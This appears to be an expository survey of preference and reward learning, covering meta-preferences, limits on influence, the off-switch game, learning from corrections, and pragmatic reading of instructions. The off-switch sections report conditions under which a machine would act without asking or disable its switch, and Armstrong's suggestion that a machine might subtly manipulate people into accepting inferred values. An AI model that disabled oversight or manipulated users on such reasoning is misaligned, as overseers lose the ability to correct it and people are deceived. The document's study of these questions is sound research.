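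Meta-preferences are also no easier to observe than other preferences. When the smoker says he wishes he didn't want to smoke, his statement is itself behaviour to explain, and so is his answer if we ask whether he wants to be guided by that wish.

Even a sincere meta-preference can be a bad guide. Someone brought up to be ashamed of resting may wish never to feel tired, and a machine that followed this wish would work them to exhaustion. When a commenter objected that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That is sensible, but someone has to identify those cases without relying on the person's own standards, since those are in doubt.

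Armstrong came to doubt whether meta-preferences form a clear category. He once ranked the *Star Wars* films and compared what he had done with his agenda. He found three things that resembled meta-preferences. He had avoided circular rankings, favoured criteria he could defend in public, and hoped to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. But he had favoured defensible criteria partly without noticing, and his hope for the film looked more like an ordinary preference. He wrote that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement. The distinction matters because, in the procedure, an ordinary preference adds to the total, while a meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences.

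### Constructing values

Armstrong rejects an assumption behind many of these objections, that a person has true values which the procedure might miss. His ranking of the films did not exist until he made it, and in another mood he would have made a different one, although *The Empire Strikes Back* would always have come near the top and *The Phantom Menace* near the bottom. He thinks that people's values in general are like this, with a few fixed and a great deal still unsettled. The procedure is meant to construct an adequate set of values from the values a person already has.

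On this view, either rule for the cake may be acceptable, provided it respects the person's preferences and avoids disaster, because the two rules aren't rival descriptions of a hidden fact. Armstrong hoped that most reasonable versions of the procedure would pass this test. He said that if a small change in the method led to a terrible result, something would be wrong with the whole approach.

The reply answers the complaint that the procedure might arrive at the wrong values, but it also gives up the original aim of inferring what a person wants. Two careful teams could construct different utility functions for the same smoker, one that keeps him supplied and one that helps him stop, and no further fact about him would show which team was right. This hardly matters for a slice of cake, but the teams' defaults could decide whether the smoker gets cigarettes or help quitting. *Ultra-simplified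 research agenda*, a five-sentence version of the proposal, concedes that any way of handling contradictory preferences and meta-preferences will be contentious, but argues that an explicit method at least lets others criticise and improve it.

Armstrong also saw that his definition makes failure hard to describe, because it is unclear how a result defined as a synthesis of someone's preferences could be a disaster for them. He answered that people have general worries about where such a process might lead, which don't fit into comparisons between two situations. He wanted designers to check the result against a few of these worries. The check depends on the designers' judgement as well as the person's, and Armstrong advised designers to be aware of when they were overriding the person.

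Armstrong expected that people would almost inevitably reject a machine's account of what they really preferred, partly because it came from a machine. He suggested involving them in constructing the account. He also suggested that if the result was clearly safe, the machine might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. Manipulation would also undermine the reason for consulting people's own standards, since the machine would be changing those standards to fit its answer.

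### Reflection and limits on influence

Later work examines what happens as people's values develop. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that a person can expect to gain by thinking more carefully about their options and values before acting. Suppose an option seems to be worth 5. On reflection, the person sees two equally likely ways of carrying it out, one worth 7 and the other worth 3. The average is still 5, but the person can now choose the one worth 7.

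The proof requires that the person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to reach after reflecting, and that they think the finer options might differ in value. If reflection takes effort, they should stop when the expected gain is no longer worth the effort.

Reflection can sometimes remove the need for weights. The smoker may see smoking as better for pleasure and abstaining as better for health. But "abstaining" covers both sitting at home with a craving and going out with a friend. If going out is both more enjoyable and healthier than smoking, he can choose it without weighing pleasure against health. London and Mohseni prove only that such an option may turn up, so some conflicts will remain.

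Their result is a good reason for a machine to encourage people to reflect before it learns from their answers. It doesn't show that the answers will be correct, because the proof measures the gain from reflecting by the values people hold afterwards. The proof also covers only people working out commitments they already have, and leaves out experiences that change what they care about.

Kanwal and Tran address those changes, including ones that machines cause. They use meta-preferences to limit how a system may change a person while it tries to help, rather than to work out what the person wants. They propose five limits. A system should not create lasting conflict between someone's urges and deeper values, lead them somewhere they would later regret, shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep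 their options open.

To set the limit on shifting preferences, the designer chooses a *baseline*, such as how the person would have developed if the system had done little or nothing. At each step, the system estimates the distance between the preferences it expects the person to have and those they would have had under the baseline. No single distance may exceed one threshold, and the sum of the distances may not exceed another. This helps prevent abuse of the limit on regret, which uses the person's preferences at the end of the process. A system could otherwise satisfy that limit by changing people until they approved of what it had done.

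Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they leave the thresholds, baseline and distance measure open. Armstrong wanted to find the meta-preferences each person already has, whereas Kanwal and Tran chose five for everyone. They acknowledge that these choices are normative and not uniquely correct.

Kanwal and Tran name addiction as a case where a baseline of no intervention gives the wrong answer, and they say that such cases may require intervention. If the smoker would have gone on craving cigarettes for another thirty years, a machine that helped the craving fade would move him away from the baseline, and the limit would penalize that just as it would penalize creating a new craving. To allow the machine to help, a designer would have to choose a different baseline for him, one in which he wants to smoke less.

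## Corrections and switch-offs read as choices

People also show what they want when they switch a machine off or push it away from something it was about to do. An engineer can program the machine simply to obey, but to infer the person's goals from these interventions, the machine again needs a model of how well people choose.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine designed to serve a person has reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, the machine has a plan worth U to the person but does not know U. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

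Suppose a household machine is about to order cigarettes for the smoker, and the order is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to him. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the man always makes the right decision, he will allow the order only when it is worth 2, so waiting is worth 1 on average. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is an average over the machine's uncertainty and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is free information, and free information cannot make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

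The argument holds only if the person's decision depends on U. If the machine were switched off at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

Real people are somewhere between these cases. Let p be the machine's probability that the order is worth 2, and q the probability that the man decides correctly. Going ahead is worth 2(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 2(p + q − 1), so waiting is better only if q is greater than p, meaning that the man is more likely to be right than the machine's own best guess. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, q is about 0.88. For a machine that is 90 per cent sure he wants the cigarettes, ordering them has an expected value of 1.6 and asking has an expected value of 1.56, so it doesn't ask.

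This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for the case where the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

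The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow a plan as it gets better. Waiting for the person's decision is favoured when the machine is uncertain about the plan and the person responds to its quality. Acting alone is favoured when the machine has a strong prior opinion and the person overrules it often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

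A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because the machine would then be of little use. In simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value by more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes the person's decision the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses this alongside a later result by Smitha Milli and others, who showed that when a person makes mistakes, a machine with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys.

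The machine's reason to leave the switch alone depends on q, the man's reliability. We cannot estimate q from a record of the orders he cancelled, because to count his correct decisions we would need to know which orders he wanted.

### Pushing a robot arm

Engineers have usually programmed robot arms to treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way while someone is pushing, then returns to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly, so a push is evidence about how to do the rest of the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) set out the method in full.

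Suppose an arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table. The person's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the length of the path, the mug's closeness to the table and its angle. The robot knows the features but has the wrong weights. When the person pushes the arm down, the program bends the nearby parts of the path smoothly to fit, keeping both ends fixed, and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates its estimated weights, θ, by the rule

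new θ = old θ + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the speed of learning. If the push raises the closeness score from 0.2 to 0.5 and α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot then plans a new path using the new weights, so a push near one table also brings the mug closer to the next.

Ten people tried this on a real arm, in tasks where it had to keep a cup upright, carry it lower or avoid passing over a laptop. They needed less force and less time than with an arm that gave way when pushed but didn't learn, and the arm's path was closer to the intended one. They rated the learning arm's understanding at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other, but found it no more predictable. The experimenters had chosen the intended path and shown it to the participants, so the study tested how well pushes convey a goal that people were given.

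A push can also change things by accident. Someone pulling the mug down may tilt it, and a robot that learned from every change would conclude that the person likes tilted mugs. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In a study with twelve people, this version learned better weights when both the height and the angle were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at correcting the height.

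That version assumes people mean to correct one thing at a time, which is another hand-written model of human error. This assumption probably does little harm with a mug, because the person can see the arm's next movement and push again. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes to the robot's surroundings as another form of correction.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

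A person who pushes a machine to correct it, or presses its off switch, could have done something else, and presumably preferred the behaviour that their action would bring about. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general method on this idea. They called feedback a *reward-rational choice* if one can model it as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some machine behaviour.

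A *trajectory*, ξ, is everything the machine does over a fixed period, and the reward function r gives each trajectory a number. The designer has to supply two things for each kind of feedback. The *choice set*, C, contains the options the person was choosing among, whether or not anyone listed them. The *grounding*, ψ, maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. A button press has no reward of its own, so the reward function scores the trajectory that the press stands for.

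| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off press | Pressing, or doing nothing | Pressing: what the machine has done so far, then staying still. Doing nothing: the whole planned trajectory |

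The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that the person chooses option c:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

If an option could stand for several trajectories, as an instruction usually can, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). The machine starts with a probability P(r) for each possible reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

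P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Reading feedback as a choice can make its meaning less literal. Experiments have found that people praise or punish a machine according to how it performed relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore read "bad" as choosing the trajectory the person had expected, and "good" as choosing the one the machine followed. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If a carpet lies on the shortest route across a room and has no footprints, people have probably been walking round it, and a robot should too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback as choices, including numerical ratings.

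To combine several pieces of feedback, the machine multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient, so a machine can give more weight to careful comparisons than to hurried pushes. The rule requires the pieces of feedback to be independent once r is known, but they often aren't. For example, someone may push a robot's arm down and then twist it to undo the tilt the push caused. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore interprets connected corrections together.

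### From "good enough" to the Boltzmann formula

Jeon and colleagues also derived the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They represented this as a condition on the person's average reward:

average reward = reward of the best option − ε,

where ε is how far the person falls short. Many patterns of choice meet this condition. They picked the one with the most *entropy*, which is the most random pattern the condition allows, so as not to assume anything else about the person.

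Entropy is −Σ P(c) log P(c). Maximising it while holding the average reward fixed, and keeping the probabilities adding up to one, gives

log P(c) = β × r(ψ(c)) + constant,

which is the Boltzmann formula. The size of the shortfall determines β. With two options worth 2 and 0, someone who falls short by 0.24 on average picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, which means β = 1. A shortfall of 1 means β = 0, and a shortfall of 1.76 means β = −1.

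This justifies the formula well if the average shortfall is all we know about a person's mistakes. But ε is measured in the same reward the machine is trying to infer, so someone has to know how well the person chooses before the inference starts. The derivation also leaves out anything else we know about the person, such as the fact that the smoker's mistakes mostly involve cigarettes.

### What an off press shows

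Suppose again that the machine is about to order cigarettes, that letting it continue is worth either −2 or 2 to the man, and that stopping it is worth 0. Before he acts, the machine gives each of the two values for continuing a probability of one half. He then presses the off switch.

If continuing is worth −2 and β is 1, he presses with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If continuing is worth 2, he presses with probability 0.12. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so if he presses, the probability that continuing is worth −2 rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88.

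| Assumed β | Chance he presses if continuing is worth −2 | Chance he presses if continuing is worth 2 | Probability of −2 after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With β = 0 the machine learns nothing from the same press, and with β = −1 it infers that he probably wanted the cigarettes.

Under β = 1, a second, independent press would raise the probability of −2 to 0.98. If the man does not press the switch at all, that is also evidence, and the probability of −2 falls to 0.12. This update makes sense if he was watching, but not if he was asleep, because then he made no choice.

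### Reversing every sign

A machine cannot learn the sign of β from the data alone, even if it can check several kinds of feedback against one another. Reversing the signs of both β and r leaves the product β × r(ψ(c)) unchanged for every option, and so does not change the probability of whatever the person did. The sign flips cancel in the same way with the negative planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

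More kinds of feedback do not help us tell an explanation from its reverse, in which r and every β have the opposite sign. Reversing all these signs at once leaves each factor in the product rule, and so the product, unchanged, so no amount of feedback changes the odds between the two explanations.

Suppose the smoker gives two kinds of feedback. He sometimes compares two recent evenings, one with cigarettes and one without, and he can cancel the machine's orders. In 88 per cent of the comparisons he says the evening without cigarettes was better, but he cancels only 12 per cent of the orders. Two explanations fit these figures equally well.

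| Value of having cigarettes | β for comparisons | β for cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

Either he would rather not smoke and fails to cancel the orders, or he wants to smoke and says the opposite.

The machine can choose between the two explanations if a designer fixes the sign of β for one kind of feedback. If β is positive for comparisons, only the first explanation remains, and the machine also learns not to assume that people want the orders they leave uncancelled. If β is positive for cancelling, only the second remains. The feedback with the fixed sign must be informative, meaning that its β is not zero and its options differ in reward. One such assumption is enough to determine the signs for all the other informative kinds, but the designer can't tell from the data which kind to trust.

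Jeon and colleagues mention a variant in which each option stands for a single action, and its value assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. In this variant, reversing the rewards does not exactly reverse the values of the actions. Suppose an action leads to a later choice between outcomes worth 2 and 0. Its value is 2, but if we reverse the rewards, its value becomes 0 rather than −2, because 0 is now the best outcome available. In principle, an observer could use this difference to tell the two explanations apart, but only because the variant assumes good choices later even from someone who is choosing badly now. If the later choices are equally perverse, the symmetry returns.

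In practice, researchers assume the signs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the formalism to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and never allows β to be negative. Ghosal and colleagues estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback. They could do this because they had assigned the goals themselves.

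A positive β is easy to defend for an emergency stop, since hardly anyone presses one to make things worse. But a single β covers everything a person does with that kind of feedback. The smoker may use the off switch sensibly when the machine is about to flood the kitchen, and fail to use it only when the machine is about to order cigarettes. His β would be positive overall, so the machine would also rely on his choices about cigarettes, the one subject on which they are unreliable.

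### Which kind of feedback someone picks

When several kinds of feedback are available, people also choose which kind to give. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, and that decision may be informative in itself. Jeon and colleagues call it a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula:

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ × Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ × Vⱼ), where the sum runs over every type j.

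Vᵢ is the average reward the person would get by using type i, allowing for their mistakes in using it. The coefficient β₀ measures how well they choose between types. The machine multiplies the probability that the person chooses type i by the probability of the particular feedback, then updates as before.

Suppose a robot's planned route to a goal crosses lava. Following the route is worth −2 if the lava is dangerous and 2 if it is harmless, and stopping is worth 0. As with the cigarettes, if the person presses the off switch and β = 1, the probability that the lava is dangerous rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Now suppose the person could have corrected the robot instead, but every possible correction would also have crossed the lava and been worth the same as the planned route. With β₀ = 1, they would choose the off switch over a correction with probability 0.85 if the lava were dangerous and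 0.44 if it were harmless. Taking this choice into account raises the probability of danger to 0.93.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people on a grid containing lava. Switching the robot off was best in one layout, where every correction went through the lava, and correcting it was best in the other. In both layouts, a robot that took account of the meta-choice could rule out more reward functions than one that ignored it. It became more confident that lava was bad when the person switched it off, and it learned more about the importance of reaching the goal when the person corrected it, because they could have switched it off instead. The rewards it inferred also worked better in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀.

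The simulated people chose by the same formula the robot used to interpret them, so the experiment shows what a robot could gain if people choose this way. Real people may choose differently. Someone may reach for the off switch because it is closer, or because they don't know how to correct a heavy arm, and Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the model. When they simulated people who chose the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was careful ended up with badly wrong beliefs. They advise dropping that assumption for people who are poor at choosing the type of feedback.

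### Learning first, then deciding whether to ask

The original off-switch game takes the machine's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage where the machine learns. The person first sends a message of comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another, and the machine uses them to estimate the person's utility function for recipes. When the machine then has a new recipe to propose, it can make it, do nothing or ask the person.

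They modelled a fallible person as someone who adds random noise to the value of each option before choosing. The machine's best decision depends on that noise and on its own uncertainty:

| | Machine certain of the person's utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | Asking is never worse than the alternatives | Asking is always best |
| Person makes errors | Asking is never best | Asking is best only if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the errors |

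Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never asked the person, while machines that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give only a best estimate, as standard neural networks do. If communication carries a penalty, a machine that is certain never asks even a person who always chooses perfectly, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything new.

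The conclusions were similar in a variant where the person cannot tell apart options of nearly equal value. But in both versions, the machine is given an accurate model of how the person errs and how large the errors are. The game therefore shows how a machine should use such a model, but not where the model comes from.

If a machine has information that a person lacks, asking the person is not always worthwhile, even if they make no errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a file-deletion example in which always asking scores 1 on average, while asking only about the riskier kind of program scores 1.75.

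In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues considered people who have no preference between two options because they can't compare them, as may happen when someone chooses between a career and a family. If a machine requires such a person to choose, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and Benavoli and colleagues proved that the person will look error-prone to the machine. Developers who use RLHF commonly force raters to choose in this way. A machine that estimated β from forced choices would classify the person as unreliable and have less reason to let them switch it off, although they had made no mistake.

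## Instructions and descriptions as evidence of what people want

Someone who can't choose between two options could say so, and someone pushing a robot's arm down could instead tell the robot to keep the mug low. People can also say what they want in situations that haven't come up yet. But to learn a reward function from a sentence, a machine needs a theory of why the person said it.

### Why this sentence and not another

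Suppose a robot is by a pond and its owner says, "Do not go into the water." The robot can stand still, walk round the pond or wade through it. A *literal* reading allows any behaviour consistent with the words, so standing still is as good as walking round. A *pragmatic* reading also takes into account why the speaker chose this sentence over the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues, who use almost the same example, point out that an owner who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

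The standard model of pragmatic reading is *rational speech acts*, from cognitive science. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every sentence at its dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses a sentence by the Boltzmann formula, favouring those that would work well on the literal listener. The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the sentence what the speaker had in mind. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. This would be true if she had eaten them all, but then she would have said "all", so her listener concludes that some are left.

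Jeon and colleagues' formula for feedback gives the same model when the choice set contains the sentences the person might have said. Each sentence has a value equal to the average reward of the behaviours it allows.

Suppose the robot's owner has one of two goals. If the owner wants the robot to stay put, standing still is worth 2 and anything else is worth 0. If the owner wants it to cross without getting wet, walking round is worth 2, standing still 0 and wading −2. "Do not go into the water" allows standing still and walking round, so it is worth 1 under either goal. With β = 1, the probabilities of three possible sentences are:

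| Owner's goal | "Stay where you are" | "Do not go into the water" | "Go to the other side" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays put | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Robot crosses dry | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

A literal listener can't tell the goals apart, because the best behaviour under either goal is consistent with the sentence. A pragmatic listener who at first considered the two goals equally likely now gives crossing a probability of about 0.7, or 0.95 if β is 3.

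The difference comes entirely from "Stay where you are", which the owner didn't say. If we delete it from the list, the two remaining sentences have the same probabilities under both goals, and the listener again gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The machine never observes this list, so it would misunderstand an owner who wanted the robot to stay put but was thinking only about the water.

### Telling someone what to do or what is good

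An *instruction* specifies which action the listener should take, while a *description* gives information about the reward function. To compare them, Sumers and colleagues imagined a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and a tourist picks one.

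Suppose a patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a solid blue one and a striped blue one, and the guide can say only one thing. In the table, the tourist follows the advice exactly and picks at random when it doesn't determine which mushroom to pick.

| Advice | Value in this patch | Average value in a random later patch |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 1 | 0.96 |
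| "Green is worth 2" | −1.33 | 1.29 |

The instruction helps later only if another patch has a spotted red mushroom. The description of blue helps in nearly every patch that contains a blue mushroom. The description of green is useless in the current patch, but it is the best of the three if the tourist will visit at least eight more patches alone.

Sumers and colleagues assume that a helpful speaker weighs these two columns according to the *horizon*, H, the total number of patches the tourist will visit:

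value of a sentence = (1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × average value later.

In simulations, instructions worked better than descriptions when H was 1, but descriptions worked better as H grew. Instructions were more useful in larger patches, where naming one colour or texture often doesn't identify the best mushroom.

A pragmatic listener can also learn general values from an instruction. If the guide recommends the spotted red mushroom over two blue ones, blue is probably bad. But how much to conclude depends on how far ahead the guide was thinking. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), listeners who assumed that the speaker was thinking about many mushroom patches, when the speaker was thinking only about the present one, read too much into the advice and did worse than a literal listener. The remedy was to infer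 how far ahead the speaker was thinking together with the rewards, given that people who give instructions are probably thinking about the present.

### How people advised the tourists

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to act as the guide. After screening, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus, for a total of 2,772 sentences. Each tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches. As the model predicted, participants preferred instructions for tourists with no more patches and descriptions for the others.

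The researchers scored each way of reading a sentence by the average reward it would earn in a random later patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. Literal reading earned 0.79, pragmatic reading that always assumed a horizon of 1 earned 0.83, and pragmatic reading that inferred the horizon earned 0.94.

All of the gain from pragmatic reading came from instructions. It raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions, because it turned advice about one mushroom into information about colours and textures, but it lowered the average reward by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions.

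The loss came from a wrong assumption about honesty. In the model, the speaker cares only about what the tourist picks, so it will say that spotted is worth 2 when the true value is 1 if the exaggeration leads to better choices. A pragmatic listener expects this, so it can't take "spotted is worth 1" literally. But the participants nearly always gave true values, even when the model predicted exaggeration, so the listener discounted accurate information.

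The screening may have made the participants look more honest than people in general. In eight test rounds, each participant had to state the value of a given feature, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave the true value fewer than seven times. This was meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, but it would also have removed people who habitually exaggerate.

### Learning from ordinary speech

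Menus remove any doubt about what the words mean. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) instead let people type whatever they liked. In the game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot round a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher, who could see the values, then sent chat messages. The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each and used the conversations to build three artificial learners.

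The simplest was a literal learner. It gave each message a score for how positive it was, then worked out what the message was about. "Good job" is about whatever the learner has just collected, "top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" is about yellow things. The learner then looked for feature values that would explain the scores:

positivity of message = Σ (value of feature × how much the message concerns it) + noise.

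The pragmatic learner added two rules. It counted a message with no obvious feeling, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it gradually gave less weight to features that the teacher didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network trained to predict the values directly from the messages and the objects collected.

The researchers recruited 148 more people to teach these learners live. The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8 per cent of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7 per cent for the literal learner and 35.0 per cent for the network. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, had earned 44.3 per cent.

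In this game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. On descriptions alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 per cent and the literal one 40.6. This doesn't contradict the mushroom result, because the two pragmatic listeners made different assumptions. The one in the robot game assumed that teachers mention what matters, which was roughly true, while the one in the mushroom game also allowed for exaggeration, though people rarely exaggerated.

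Ordinary requests are often instructions and descriptions at once. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The choice of flight suggests that the customer may like JetBlue, high prices or both. The wording suggests that the airline is what matters. Lin and colleagues therefore modelled a request as a mixture:

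P(request | reward) = α × P(request, to get the right flight now) + (1 − α) × P(request, to describe the reward).

They gave the two parts of the mixture equal weight (α = 0.5) and tested the model on a game in which one player, the customer, had secret preferences over eight features of flights and another player tried to book the flight the customer liked best. The dataset contained 2,568 requests from 813 games. After reading the requests in a game, the model had to pick the customer's favourite from new sets of three flights. It was right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent when it used only the descriptive part of the mixture and 52.8 per cent when it used only the flight requested. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly would give about 60 per cent.

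The wording mattered most early in a game, because people started with their strongest preferences. Later they tended to repeat themselves, but each new flight they asked for still revealed something about the other features. The test used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so it probably overstates how well the method would work for an average customer.

### Language models as listeners

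These systems depended on small vocabularies or training data collected for one game. Large language models already encode a lot of information about how people use words, so researchers have started using them to interpret instructions.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations and instructions to learn a reward function for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The user guides the arm along a path and gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model, GPT-4o, lists which details of the scene matter for that instruction. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when the other details change. This method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that simply gave the instruction to the network.

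If the user says only "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, compares the user's path with the shortest one. If the path bends away from the table, GPT-5 can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the table". In a simulated test with six preferences, the rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Of the details that GPT-4o then marked as relevant, 71 per cent were relevant, compared with 53 per cent for the vague instructions and 79 per cent for clear ones. The words and the path each supplied information that the other lacked. The method still assumes that the user's demonstrations are Boltzmann-rational.

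Language models may be better at supplying background knowledge than at predicting what a speaker would say. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) studied remarks about prices, which people often exaggerate. Combining a language model with rational speech acts matched human interpretations better than asking the model directly. The match was worse when the language model supplied the probability of each remark as well as the background expectations. *Where and What* (2026) similarly uses a language model in an explicit Bayesian calculation, which compares how likely a shopper's remarks would be if they liked an item and if they disliked it.

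Models also misjudge how widely a statement applies, as the listeners with the wrong horizon did. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested models that remember users' preferences and write to other people on their behalf. Someone may enjoy jokes in a chat but not want them in a letter to the bank. Even frontier models often applied preferences where they didn't belong, and the models that followed preferences most faithfully made this mistake more often. Better reasoning and explicit warnings did not fully solve the problem. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that capable models followed preferences less well when users expressed them indirectly, and had further trouble applying them in new situations.

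Another way to learn what people want is to question them. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions based on how much information their answers are likely to provide, and it recommended films better than a model that devised its own questions. The users in that test were language models, each playing a person whose tastes the researchers had written down. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that turns conversations into rules about what a user likes, on the assumption that those preferences stay stable while the system is in use. That assumption would not hold for the smoker, who says one thing in the morning and another at night.

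### What the listener takes for granted

In the mushroom, robot and flight games, the researchers gave the speakers their goals. The guides had to pass a quiz on the value of every feature, the robot's teachers could see the value of every object, and the flight customers had a list of preferences. The researchers could therefore check the inferred preferences against the assigned ones, but every speaker knew exactly what they were supposed to want. Lin and colleagues left the question of how people talk about their real preferences to future work.

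Suppose the smoker tells his household machine, "Don't buy cigarettes." He may want to give up, or he may already have a full packet. He may be trying to please someone, such as his doctor, or he may be wrong about what would make him happy. To infer his goals, the machine has to assume that he is being truthful, knows what he wants, and uses words as its model predicts.

A statement can be helpful without being true. If the smoker fears the machine will give in when he asks for cigarettes at night, he may tell it that he hates smoking, when he actually enjoys it and wants to stop anyway. The exaggeration would get him the help he wants, but a machine that took it literally would infer the wrong preferences. Rational speech acts also assumes that β is positive, which neither sentences nor button presses can confirm on their own.

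A proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, October 2026) shows why a longer record may not help. In the proof, a model advises someone based on an archive of diaries and messages. Two possible worlds produce exactly the same archive, but a different action is best for the person in each. In one example, the person is deciding whether to join a church, and the worlds differ only in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed.

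Because the archive is the same, any procedure that relies on it recommends each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions add up to at most one, so at least one of them is no more than one half, and in one of the worlds the procedure is wrong at least half the time. Adding more entries doesn't change this if both worlds would produce the same entries. Alpay and Alpay present the result as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

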